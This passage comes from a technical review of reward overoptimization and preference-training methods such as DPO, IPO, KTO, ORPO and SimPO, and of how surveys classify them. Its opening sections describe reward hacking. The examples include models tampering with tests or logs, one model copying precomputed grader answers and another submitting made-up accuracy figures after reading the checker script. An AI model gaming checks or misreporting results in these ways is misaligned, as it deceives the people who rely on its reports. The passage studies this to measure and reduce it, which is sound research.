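- At the evaluator level, it learns the weaknesses of a particular judge.
- At the environment level, it tampers with the tests, logs or tools through which people check its work.

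Wang and colleagues describe hacking as a structural instability of training on proxies rather than a collection of bugs. Pan and colleagues, whose survey of reward models for reasoning has a chapter on hacking, make a similar argument. They write that failures to credit the right step, a preference for long answers, and unfaithful reasoning are "not independent bugs" but come from a single tension between the proxy reward and the quality of the reasoning.

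Such frameworks help show how a new hack is related to an old one, but it is harder to say what evidence would count against them. Pan and colleagues concede that their perspective makes no formal predictions and offer it as a diagnostic checklist. The compression hypothesis comes closer to a testable claim, because Wang and colleagues use it to explain why hacking gets worse as models get smarter.

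The evidence on whether more capable models overoptimize more is mixed. Gao's larger policy did not overoptimize more than the smaller one, and Rafailov's larger models overoptimized less, although a larger model in DPO also captures the preferences better. But a 2022 study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, which Casper and colleagues cite, found reward hacking more likely as agents became more capable. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately and warned that their curves might stop holding once models could.

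The surveys mostly name and organize the problem, while the comparisons measure it. Casper and colleagues repeat some figures, such as a finding that people missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries even with unlimited time. However, they cite Gao's paper on overoptimization without including its curves, so a reader learns that optimizing against a reward model can go too far, but not at what point this happens or how much a larger reward model helps.

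### When a program does the checking

Replacing the learned reward model with a program, as RLVR does, seems to leave less to exploit, though Wang and colleagues object that such a checker is reliable but narrow. It rewards any correct final answer, so guessing or inventing the steps can earn the same reward as solving the problem. With coding agents, the policy may also be able to access the checker itself.

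*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models take such shortcuts. The models worked in a sandbox with a command line and Python, on multi-step jobs such as analyzing logs or building a prediction pipeline. Every job had an honest solution. In one run, OpenAI's o3 listed the files in its folder, found precomputed answers meant for the grader, and copied them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, saw that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted made-up accuracy figures with an empty model file.

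Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero. The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 (0.6%), which share an architecture and pretraining. V3's later training was mostly supervised fine-tuning, whereas R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero had the higher exploit rate in all four task families.

The gap is large, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Thaman calls it a "controlled sibling comparison" in the abstract but later explains that it is observational, since the two models differ in everything that happened after pretraining. R1-Zero wasn't trained on the supervised examples that teach a model to do a task as asked, which could account for part of the gap.

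The sample is also small. Each model attempted 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of one to seven linked tasks, or 180 tasks counting every link. The published rates match 1 exploit in 180 for V3 and 25 in 180 for R1-Zero. If these are the actual counts, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but V3's rate depends on a single exploit, and tasks within a chain are not independent. The benchmark also tests finished models, so it shows a tendency to exploit checkers but doesn't show that R1-Zero exploited the ones in its own training.

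Some exploits are easy to prevent. When Thaman made the environments harder to exploit, for example by removing access to the grader's files, exploit rates fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, and the models completed as many tasks as before. Models that almost never used exploits on the standard tasks used them more often on harder versions, which suggests that a low exploit rate partly reflects how easy the tasks are to solve honestly.

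### How far better reward models and KL limits help

A developer could accept all of this and still argue that overoptimization is manageable by stopping near the peak of the gold score and using larger reward models and more labels to move the peak further out. Gao's results support both steps. Fresh labels should also help. If training covers the same total distance d in k rounds, each with a new reward model, Gao's reinforcement-learning formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, two rounds would raise the gain from about 1.4 to 2.3. This assumes the constants stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

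The difficulty is knowing where the peak is, since the proxy's score keeps rising past it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, offer a rule. They argue that the best achievable gain grows as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL. If K is much smaller than log M, the developer wastes information in the data. If it is much larger, the extra freedom goes into exploiting errors. The limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies raising it by only about 0.7.

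They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality with noiseless labels and 95% to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxies, log M fitted about as well as its square root. The labels were synthetic, and the team reweighted or selected existing answers without training a policy, so the rule still needs a test under real RLHF.

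A KL penalty helps less against overoptimization than its place in the standard objective suggests. In Gao's experiments, it raised the proxy score at a given KL distance from the initial policy but not the gold score, and had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings. Eisenstein and colleagues add that the penalty does not correct the reward model's errors, and that developers want the policy to move away from its starting point where the improvement is real. They found that the penalty and ensembles of reward models complement each other. When the ensemble's members were pretrained separately, quality declined during reinforcement learning only with members of the smallest size, as judged by a larger reward model.

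These measures all bring the policy closer to what the labels reward, so they can't correct a fault in the labels. A more accurate reward model will learn people's preference for agreement more accurately, and a KL penalty keeps the policy near a starting model that may already flatter. Reducing sycophancy requires labelers who can check the facts, or a separate test that a model must pass before release. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it would add such a test.

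## What DPO and its variants compute

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the same preference pairs used to train a reward model and optimizes the same KL-penalized objective as standard RLHF, but without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method by rewriting the reward model's loss as a loss on the policy. Most later variants change one or two parts of that loss.

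### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

For a single prompt x, the RLHF objective is the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers y that the policy writes. The first step is to find the policy that maximizes it. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

where

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. In the earlier example of two equally likely answers that score 1.5 and 0.5, with β = 1, Z is 3.07 and the best policy writes the first answer 73% of the time.

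Nobody can compute Z for a real language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. The next step therefore solves the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

In the example, the first answer's log-ratio is log(0.73/0.5), or 0.38, and log Z is 1.12, which add up to the score of 1.5. Anyone who had the best policy could recover every answer's reward, up to a constant shared by all answers to the prompt.

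The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so this constant cancels. The log-ratios of the two answers are 0.38 and −0.62. Their difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, the same preference probability that the original scores give.

The best policy is still unknown, so the last step puts the policy in training in its place and looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Writing h(y) for the log-ratio log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), the result is

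DPO loss = −log σ(β · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)])

This is the reward model's training loss with β · h(y) as the score. To compute it, a developer needs only the probabilities that the policy and the frozen reference model give to two existing answers. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) count two models in memory for DPO and four for PPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues also extend the derivation to rankings of more than two answers, where the constant cancels in the same way.

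Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, in proportion to

β · σ(β · [h(rejected) − h(chosen)])

As in reward-model training, pairs ranked in the wrong order get the largest updates. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation gives the same best policy as RLHF only under certain conditions:

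- The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so a single reward function plus noise explains them. DPO has no more protection than a reward model against labelers who disagree about values.
- Training reaches the optimum. The formula that links reward to policy describes the best policy, and DPO applies it to a policy that is still learning.
- The data are adequate. The loss has to average over many labels for pairs that cover the answers the policy might write, and in practice most pairs have one label.
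- The reference model gives every answer a probability above zero, since otherwise some log-ratios are undefined.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, state that for an idealized loss that averages over the true preference probabilities, the best policies under RLHF and DPO coincide exactly if the Bradley-Terry model fits. The result doesn't extend to a policy trained on a finite dataset or one whose training stopped early.

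The pairs should also come from the reference model. When a public dataset's source model is unavailable, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues first fine-tune the model on the chosen answers and use the result as the reference. This reduces the mismatch between the reference and the source model but doesn't remove it.

The two surveys devoted to DPO, by Xiao and colleagues and by Liu, Fang and colleagues (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025), each reproduce the derivation in about a page. Neither discusses at that point what happens when the derivation's conditions fail, although several of the variants they list later address such failures.

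### IPO: a gap to stop at

Suppose training has made the chosen answer about 7 times as likely as it is under the reference model, a log-ratio of +2, and the rejected answer about a twentieth as likely, a log-ratio of −3. The gap between the log-ratios is 5. With β at 0.1, the default in the original DPO experiments, σ(0.5) is 0.62 and the DPO loss is 0.47. The sigmoid factor in the update, σ(−0.5), is still 0.38, so training keeps pushing the two answers apart. This happens at any finite gap, because the loss never reaches zero.

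Contradictory labels would stop it. If 80% of the labels for this pair favored the chosen answer, the average loss would be lowest at a gap of 13.9. But a pair with only one label can't show disagreement, and three labelers would all pick the more popular answer about half the time.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that when the data contain only choices of A over B, the best policy never writes B, however large the weight on the KL penalty. In theory a reward model has the same problem, since its best score for A would be infinitely higher than its score for B. In practice, developers regularize the reward model and it never fits the labels that closely, so its scores stay moderate. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this accidental protection because it has no reward model.

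Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the log loss with a squared distance from a target gap:

IPO loss = (h(chosen) − h(rejected) − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1 the target is 5, so the pair above has an IPO loss of exactly zero and training leaves it alone.

| Gap in log-ratios | DPO loss | Effect of the DPO update | IPO loss | Effect of the IPO update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
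| 0 | 0.69 | pushes apart | 25 | pushes apart |
| 5 | 0.47 | pushes apart | 0 | none |
| 10 | 0.31 | pushes apart | 25 | pulls together |
| 50 | 0.007 | pushes apart, very weakly | 2,025 | pulls together |

If 80% of the labels favor the chosen answer, the IPO loss is lowest at a gap of 3. Unanimous labels raise this gap only to 5, so a single label can't lead to an extreme policy. However, every unanimous pair gets the same target, whether the chosen answer is slightly better or far better.

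### DPO and IPO as members of a family

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derive both methods from a single objective, which is to maximize the average of Ψ(p) minus the KL penalty. Here p is the probability that people prefer the policy's answer to one from the model that supplied the data, and Ψ is any function that never decreases.

Taking Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) gives the objective of RLHF and DPO, provided the Bradley-Terry model holds. This function has no upper limit and grows steeply near certainty. Raising the preference probability from 98% to 99% increases it about as much as raising the probability from 50% to 67%, although the second change would satisfy far more people. Taking Ψ(p) = p gives IPO, which weights every percentage point equally. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, calls IPO "preference model free" because its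 derivation doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model.

Generalized preference optimization (GPO), a framework from Google DeepMind, groups the methods by the shape of the loss. Let z be β times the gap in log-ratios. Different functions of z then give different methods:

| Loss | Method | Value at z = 0.5 | When the push apart ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(1 + e^(−z)) | DPO | 0.47 | never |
| (z − 1/2)² | IPO, up to a constant factor | 0 | at z = 1/2, and then it reverses |
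| max(0, 1 − z) | SLiC | 0.5 | at z = 1 |

The log loss and the hinge loss (the last row) both appear in Wirth and colleagues' 2017 table of ways to fit a utility function. To that extent, choosing among DPO, IPO and SLiC repeats a choice that researchers already faced in preference-based reinforcement learning, except that the loss now applies to the policy's log-ratio instead of a learned score.

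*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) lists GPO as one of 20 variants of DPO, but GPO is better understood as a family that includes several of the others. Its general form doesn't capture every detail of these methods. For example, the version of SLiC given by Liu, Fang and colleagues applies the hinge to the policy's own log-probabilities, without a reference model, and adds a term for supervised fine-tuning.

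### What the gap leaves free

DPO and IPO both depend only on the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. A pair with log-ratios of −4 and −9 has the same gap as a pair with +2 and −3, so both have a DPO loss of 0.47 and an IPO loss of zero. In the first pair, however, training has made the chosen answer about 55 times less likely than under the reference model. The lost probability must have gone to other answers, which the loss doesn't constrain. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues attributed overoptimization in DPO to this freedom.

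Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, show that a policy that minimizes the DPO loss can give more probability to an answer no labeler saw than to an answer preferred in every label. In their example, the reference model writes each of two answers half the time and never writes a third, and the only label prefers the first answer to the second. One policy that minimizes the loss writes the first answer 10% of the time, the second never, and the third 90% of the time.

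PPO can't produce this policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for any policy that gives an answer the reference model never writes. That difference depends on the reference model giving the third answer zero probability, which the original DPO derivation rules out. If the reference model wrote that answer occasionally, DPO could raise its probability just as freely, but PPO could also come to favour it if the reward model overrated it. Xu and colleagues agree that reward models make such errors, but argue that PPO suffers less because it applies the KL penalty to answers the policy generates during training. In their artificial task with eight prompts and eight possible answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that answer was missing from the data.

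IPO has the same fault. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO, like DPO, limits how far the ratio of the two answers' probabilities moves from its value under the reference model, but not how far either probability moves. The KL penalty in the original objective limits both.

Training doesn't have to lower the chosen answer's probability. The DPO update pushes that probability up and the rejected answer's down, so if each answer's probability were stored separately, the chosen answer would normally become more likely. But a language model uses the same weights for both answers, which often share many words, so an update that makes the rejected answer less likely can make the chosen one less likely too.

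### KTO: one answer at a time

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs no pairs. Each training example is a prompt and one answer, which someone has marked as desirable or undesirable. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, take its form from prospect theory, the account by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. The loss is

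for a desirable answer: λ_D · [1 − σ(β · (h(y) − z₀))]

for an undesirable answer: λ_U · [1 − σ(β · (z₀ − h(y)))]

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable answers count, and z₀ is the reference point, the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. With both weights at 1, β = 0.1 and z₀ = 0, a desirable answer with a log-ratio of +2 has a loss of 0.45, and an undesirable one with a log-ratio of −3 has a loss of 0.43. If the policy drifted far enough from the reference model to raise z₀ to 1, the desirable answer's loss would rise to 0.48. A policy that makes good answers more likely only through general drift therefore lowers its loss by less than the log-ratio alone would suggest.

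The z₀ term is weaker than a real KL penalty. Training treats z₀ as a constant when computing each update, so z₀ changes the size of the update but doesn't pull the policy back toward the reference model. The value is also a rough estimate, because sampling from the policy is slow. Instead, Ethayarajh and colleagues match each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, average the log-ratios, and replace a negative average with zero.

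KTO also differs from DPO in how it treats difficult examples. When the policy gets a pair badly wrong, DPO makes nearly the largest possible update. KTO's sigmoid is flat at both ends, so a desirable answer with a log-ratio of −60 gets about 1% of the largest update. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against mislabeled answers, since an answer labeled desirable may be mislabeled if its log-ratio is very low. They acknowledge that the policy can also end up learning little from examples that are correct but hard to learn.

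Desirable and undesirable answers rarely come in equal numbers, and the weights can correct for this. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that give the desirable answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. With one desirable answer for every ten undesirable ones, λ_D would be 10 to 15 times λ_U.

Developers can also split existing preference pairs into single answers by marking the chosen one desirable and the other undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues do this but call the assumption naive. Both answers to an easy prompt may be good, and a pair shows only which one is better.

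They also argue that DPO can favor the response that only a minority of labelers prefer. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer A to B, but the reference model produces A 30% of the time and B 70%. With β = 1, the best DPO policy still produces B 61% of the time. The arithmetic is right, but the RLHF objective has the same best policy, so the result isn't specific to DPO. It happens because the KL penalty is strong enough to outweigh a narrow majority. With β = 0.1, the best policy produces A 96% of the time.

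KTO's loss rewards the log-ratio of each desirable answer separately, so it pushes those log-ratios up, which DPO's loss does not guarantee because it depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. But Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that if KTO's learning rate is too high, the log-ratios of desirable and undesirable answers both fall.

### ORPO: preference training inside supervised fine-tuning

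The standard pipeline fine-tunes on example answers first and then trains on preferences. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) does both at once and needs no reference model. *RainbowPO* (2024) gives the loss as

ORPO loss = −log p(chosen) − λ · log σ(log odds(chosen) − log odds(rejected))

where p(y) is the average probability of the answer's tokens (the geometric mean) and odds(y) is p(y)/(1 − p(y)). The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer, with an adjustment for length. It raises the chosen answer's probability directly, so the loss can't fall to its minimum while that probability collapses. It gives no direct protection against the policy drifting away from its starting point on other prompts.

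If the chosen answer's average token probability is 0.5 and the rejected answer's is 0.3, their odds are 1 and 0.43. Then σ of the difference in log-odds is 0.7, so the preference term is −log 0.7, or 0.36. The supervised term is −log 0.5, or 0.69. With the preference term weighted by λ = 0.1, the total is 0.73, nearly all of it from the supervised term.

In *ORPO* (2024), Hong and colleagues compare odds instead of probabilities. They argue that a loss based on probabilities suppresses rejected answers too harshly in a model that is still learning the task. In the example, the ratio of the odds is 2.3 but the ratio of the probabilities is only 1.7. To reach 2.3, a loss based on probabilities would have to push the rejected answer's average from 0.3 down to 0.21.

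*LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, defines the odds ratio as the policy's probability of one answer divided by its probability of the other. Hong and colleagues decided against using this probability ratio in ORPO, so a reader who implemented ORPO from the survey's formula would get a different method.

### SimPO: the policy's own likelihood as the reward

The DPO reward compares the policy with the reference model, but at deployment the policy writes answers according to its own probabilities, which can rank answers differently. In the example pair, suppose the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers are −42 and −32 under the reference model and −40 and −35 under the policy. The log-ratios are +2 and −3, as before, so the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly and the IPO loss is zero. But the policy is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely to write the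 rejected answer as the chosen one.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves a general version of this for IPO. If the reference model favors the rejected answer by more than the target gap, a policy with zero loss must still favor it. Here the reference model favors the rejected answer by 10 and the target is 5. Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose of training, since a KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near the reference model even where that model is wrong.

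Simple preference optimization (SimPO), which Meng and colleagues introduced in *SimPO* (2024), drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as the reward:

r(y) = (β / number of tokens in y) · log π(y|x)

SimPO loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − γ)

According to *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), this makes the reward rank answers in the same order as their likelihood, which DPO often fails to do. Strictly, the order matches likelihood per token. If the chosen answer in the example has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 25, their average log-probabilities per token are −1.0 and −1.4, so SimPO ranks the chosen answer higher even though the policy is less likely to write it in full.

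Dividing by length has a separate purpose. Every extra token lowers an answer's total probability, so without the division a long chosen answer would start at a disadvantage, and training would have to inflate its probability to compensate. *MDPO* (2025), which adapts preference training to mathematics, describes the division as a safeguard against longer but lower-quality answers.

The margin γ encourages a wider gap between the two answers' rewards. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the rewards in the example are −2 and −2.8, and the loss is 0.55, compared with 0.37 without the margin. The loss encourages the chosen answer's reward to exceed the other's by at least γ but doesn't guarantee it, although *MDPO* describes γ as ensuring this. IPO stops widening the gap once it reaches its target, while SimPO's loss is still 0.69 when the gap equals γ and continues to favor a wider one.

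The symbol β also changes meaning, weighting the KL penalty in DPO but only scaling the rewards in SimPO. Meng and colleagues report that in some settings SimPO works better with a β as large as 10, a hundred times DPO's default. Running both methods with the same β is therefore not a fair comparison.

Leaving out the reference model saves memory, but Meng and colleagues note that DPO could use just as little memory if developers computed the reference model's probabilities separately from training, which is not standard practice. Without a reference model in the loss, developers have to rely on a low learning rate or short training to keep the policy near its starting point.

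The four variants respond to different problems, and none of them addresses all three in the table.

| Method | Does the push stop when labels are unanimous? | Does the loss raise good answers in their own right? | Does the loss refer to a reference model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No, it only weakens | No | Yes, through the gap |
| IPO | Yes, at the target gap | No | Yes, through the gap |
| KTO | Not completely, but it fades quickly | Yes | Yes, for each answer |
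| ORPO | No, it only weakens | Yes, by supervised fine-tuning | No |
| SimPO | No, it only weakens | No | No |

### Weighted, robust, step-level and iterative methods

Dozens of other variants keep most of the DPO loss and adjust how it uses the data. Weighted methods change how much each pair counts or, like BetaDPO, adapt β during training. Robust methods reduce the effect of bad or unrepresentative labels. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) estimates preferences cautiously when their strength is uncertain, and another method minimizes the loss for the worst-off group of labelers. Liu, Fang and colleagues list that second method as GRPO, the same abbreviation as an unrelated reinforcement-learning algorithm. Step-level methods compare single steps of a solution, so that a late error doesn't count against the correct steps before it.

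Iterative DPO most directly addresses the problem of unseen answers by collecting new pairs from the improved policy between rounds. If the policy in Xu's example drifted to the third answer, a new round of comparisons would include that answer, and labelers could reject it.

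## How surveys sort the algorithms

Surveys variously classify iterative DPO as a kind of optimization, a learning framework, or a way to fix the mismatch between old data and a changing policy. All three descriptions are accurate. Each method combines several design choices, so its category depends on which one a survey sorts by first. By March 2025, there were well over a hundred papers on DPO alone.

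### Five schemes

Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, object to the customary split between reinforcement-learning methods such as PPO and supervised methods such as DPO. They think the split hides how much the two have in common. Borrowing from the paper that introduced GRPO, they write every method's update in one form:

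update = average of δ · ∇ log π(token)

Here ∇ log π(token) is the direction to change the weights to make a token more probable. The coefficient δ sets how far to move in that direction, or in the opposite direction if δ is negative. If developers fine-tune only on correct solutions, δ is 1 for tokens in correct solutions and 0 for tokens in wrong ones. In DPO, with β = 0.1 and a gap of 5 between the log-ratios, δ is 0.038 for the chosen answer and −0.038 for the rejected one.

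"Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models" sorts the algorithms by how many answers they need to compute δ. Point-wise methods such as KTO need one, pair-wise methods such as DPO need two, and list-wise methods such as GRPO need a whole group. A fourth category doesn't change the weights, and instead rewrites the prompt or steers the output. The algorithm is one of four components in the survey's scheme, along with the model, the data and the feedback. The scheme treats whether the policy generates its own training answers as a property of the data, so DPO can train on existing answers or on new ones from the policy, provided something can judge the new ones.

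Wang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of LLM Alignment Techniques*, also use four headings: reward model, feedback, reinforcement learning and optimization. They divide these into 13 narrower questions, such as whether the labels come from people or an AI, and answer them for each method in a table.

Jiang and colleagues sort the algorithms into four groups by how training uses the preferences. The first group maximizes a learned reward, as in RLHF, and the second fine-tunes on the preferred answers only. Contrastive methods raise the probability of better answers and lower that of worse ones. The last group includes the preference signal in the model's input and trains the model to write answers that match it.

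The remaining two schemes cover DPO alone. Xiao and colleagues arrange the work by research question. After comparing DPO with RLHF, they discuss the implicit reward, the kinds of feedback, the KL penalty and reference model, online training, reward hacking, and the alignment tax, which is the loss of other abilities during preference training. Liu, Fang and colleagues use four branches: data strategy (the preference data), learning framework (how the policy learns from the data), constraint mechanism (what keeps the policy near its starting point), and model property (side effects such as overlong answers).

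### The axes under the labels

Six choices recur in these schemes under various names:

- **Reward.** A separate model scores the answers, or the policy's own probabilities imply a score.
- **Answers per label.** A label can apply to one answer, a pair or a ranked list.
- **Source of the data.** The answers are fixed in advance, or the policy writes them during training. Liu, Fang and colleagues add active learning, where the system picks the pairs that are most worth labeling.
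- **Reference model.** It can stay frozen, be updated during training, or be absent.
- **Level.** The judgment or the update can apply to tokens, reasoning steps, whole answers or turns of a conversation.
- **Divergence.** Developers can measure the policy's distance from the reference model in several ways.

Suppose the reference model writes answers A and B half the time each, and the policy always writes A. The KL penalty in the RLHF objective, called reverse KL, is log 2, or 0.69. Forward KL swaps the two distributions and is infinite here, because the policy never writes B. Under reverse KL, a policy can therefore stop giving some of its old answers and incur only a modest penalty, which is why both Liu, Fang and colleagues and Wang, Bi and colleagues connect it with a loss of variety. f-DPO lets developers choose among several divergences.

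Even plain DPO is hard to place on this axis. Liu, Fang and colleagues write that it typically uses reverse KL, as RLHF does. But they and Gao, Song and colleagues also cite a paper by Ji and colleagues, who argue that DPO in effect minimizes forward KL. The reverse KL description fits the objective from which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived DPO, while the forward KL argument concerns what the loss does when training on a fixed dataset.

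### Six methods in six schemes

The table classifies six methods under the five schemes and under the 2017 scheme of Wirth and colleagues, which sorts algorithms by whether they learn a policy, a preference model or a utility function. Placements in the 2017 and June 2024 columns are based on those surveys' definitions, while most in the later columns are the surveys' own.

| Method | 2017: what it learns | June 2024: use of the signal | July 2024: 13 questions | Sept. 2024: answers per update | Oct. 2024: research question | March 2025: branch of DPO |
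|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Utility function | RLHF | Explicit reward, on-policy | Point-wise | Comparison with DPO | Background |
| DPO | Policy | Contrastive | Implicit reward, off-policy | Pair-wise | Comparison with RLHF | Pairs, offline, whole answers |
| KTO | Outside its scope | Contrastive | Implicit reward, binary labels | Point-wise | Kinds of feedback | Single labels |
| SimPO | Policy | Contrastive | No reward model, no reference | Pair-wise | Reference model, and reward hacking | No reference, and length |
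| Online DPO | Policy | Contrastive | Implicit reward, off-policy, online | Pair-wise | Online DPO | Online learning |
| GRPO | Utility function | RLHF | Not listed | List-wise | Outside its scope | Background |

DPO's place in the 2017 column makes it look less novel than it did in 2023. The 2017 survey has two entries under policy learning, and one is Wilson's 2012 algorithm. Jiang and colleagues describe that algorithm as building a preference model out of the policy, so that fitting the preferences trains the policy. DPO does this too, but with log-ratios where Wilson used a distance between trajectories. DPO could also reasonably be filed under utility functions, since its loss is the standard sigmoid loss with the log-ratio as the utility. The 2017 categories treat the policy and the utility function as separate objects, but in DPO they are the same network.

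Both DPO surveys put SimPO in two categories because it both drops the reference model and divides the log-probability by length. Xiao and colleagues discuss it under the reference model but list its formula under reward hacking. The surveys disagree about whether SimPO has a reward. Wang, Bi and colleagues put dashes in its reward-model columns, while Liu, Fang and colleagues say that its average log-probability is an implicit reward.

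Whether GRPO counts as list-wise or point-wise depends on how the categories are defined. GRPO computes a coefficient for each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer gets a coefficient of 1.73. If three of the four are correct, each correct answer gets only 0.58. Gao, Song and colleagues call GRPO list-wise because each coefficient depends on the whole group. But training then applies the coefficients to one answer at a time, and they concede in an appendix that GRPO is point-wise by that standard.

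They apply the rule less strictly to a related method, ReMax, which subtracts the reward of the answer the policy writes when it always takes the most probable token. ReMax needs two answers to compute its coefficient, and they say it should be pair-wise, but they put it under point-wise methods to make the text easier to read. KTO's classification is also doubtful under this rule, because its reference point is in practice an average over other examples in the batch.

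The labels "online" and "offline" cause the most confusion. Wang, Bi and colleagues call optimization offline if it relies on data already collected, and separately call it on-policy if the policy wrote the answers during training. They classify an Anthropic system that used reinforcement learning with AI labels as on-policy and offline. But they classify Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which a model judges its own answers and trains on the resulting pairs in repeated rounds, as off-policy and online. Gao, Song and colleagues would call the Anthropic system online, because a reward model scores new answers during training. They acknowledge that the field has no agreed definition. Some researchers count RLHF with a fixed reward model as offline, arguing that a fixed model can't keep representing the people it learned from.

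Surveys also assign PPO to different levels. Wang, Bi and colleagues record a response-level reward for InstructGPT, whereas Xiao and colleagues call classic RLHF token-level. Each label describes one part of the method, because the reward model scores the whole answer and the value model spreads the credit over tokens. Liu, Fang and colleagues use "sentence-level" to mean the complete answer, as in ordinary DPO, but they also put FactAlign under that heading, even though it uses factuality judgments on individual sentences.

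### How the surveys judge one another

Liu, Fang and colleagues wrote the latest of the five surveys and criticize the others most harshly. They say that two of them, one by Gao, Song and colleagues and the other by Winata and colleagues (*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*), use simplified categories that overlook technical distinctions. They find "significant conceptual overlaps" in Wang, Bi and colleagues' scheme, since reinforcement learning is itself a form of optimization. They think Xiao and colleagues' research questions are useful for identifying problems but break up the connections between methods.

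The first complaint about Gao, Song and colleagues is fair. Seven of the nine loss functions in their main table are pair-wise, so DPO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO fall into the same category. These four differ in whether the loss ever stops widening the gap between the answers and whether anything keeps the probability of good answers from falling. Sorting by the number of answers doesn't capture either difference.

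The second complaint is justified for the headings of Wang, Bi and colleagues, who discuss SimPO under "reference-free RL" although it involves no reinforcement learning. The overlap does less harm than it might, because the 13 questions are mostly distinct and a reader can ignore the headings. The survey's current version, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, instead sorts by data source and token weight.

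Only some of the four branches used by Liu, Fang and colleagues come from different components of the DPO loss, although they say all four do, and the branches overlap as a result. The reference model and the divergence are parts of the loss, but an online DPO run can use exactly the same loss as an offline one, and length bias and falling likelihoods are results of training. A method that changes the loss or the training setup to correct one of these results therefore belongs in two branches. For example, their passage on distribution shift, under model property, refers readers to online methods already described under learning framework.

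Liu, Fang and colleagues list several methods in three places. Curri-DPO trains on the pairs with the widest rating gaps first and then on harder ones, and it uses the model from each stage as the reference for the next. It appears under data quality, offline learning and changing reference models. sDPO, which trains on a dataset in successive portions, appears under the same three headings.

Multiple entries would be harmless if the branches were separate questions, all answered for every method. Liu, Fang and colleagues instead mostly put a paper in the branch where it contributes something new. KTO has its main entry under single labels, for example, so a reader has to work out from its formula that it uses a reference model and can train offline. Wang, Bi and colleagues answer every question for every method, which makes the table duller but lets a reader find all the methods that share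 a property.

Initials are also an unreliable way to look up a method. In the survey by Liu, Fang and colleagues, CPO and SPO each stand for three different methods. They call their survey the first comprehensive analysis devoted to DPO, but shortly before that they criticize Xiao and colleagues, whose earlier survey has the same main title.

Critics of a rival survey's categories object to overlap and missing detail, but they seldom ask whether the categories help anyone choose a method. A developer would want to know whether two methods in the same category cost about the same, fail in the same way or produce equally good models.

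### Cost and failure

The axes predict fairly well how much compute a method needs. Xiao and colleagues cite OPTune, a method for making online DPO more efficient, whose developers found that generating new answers took about 70% of training time. At that rate, a run that takes 100 hours online would take about 30 on answers collected beforehand. Methods without a reference model also need less compute because they run only one model over each answer.

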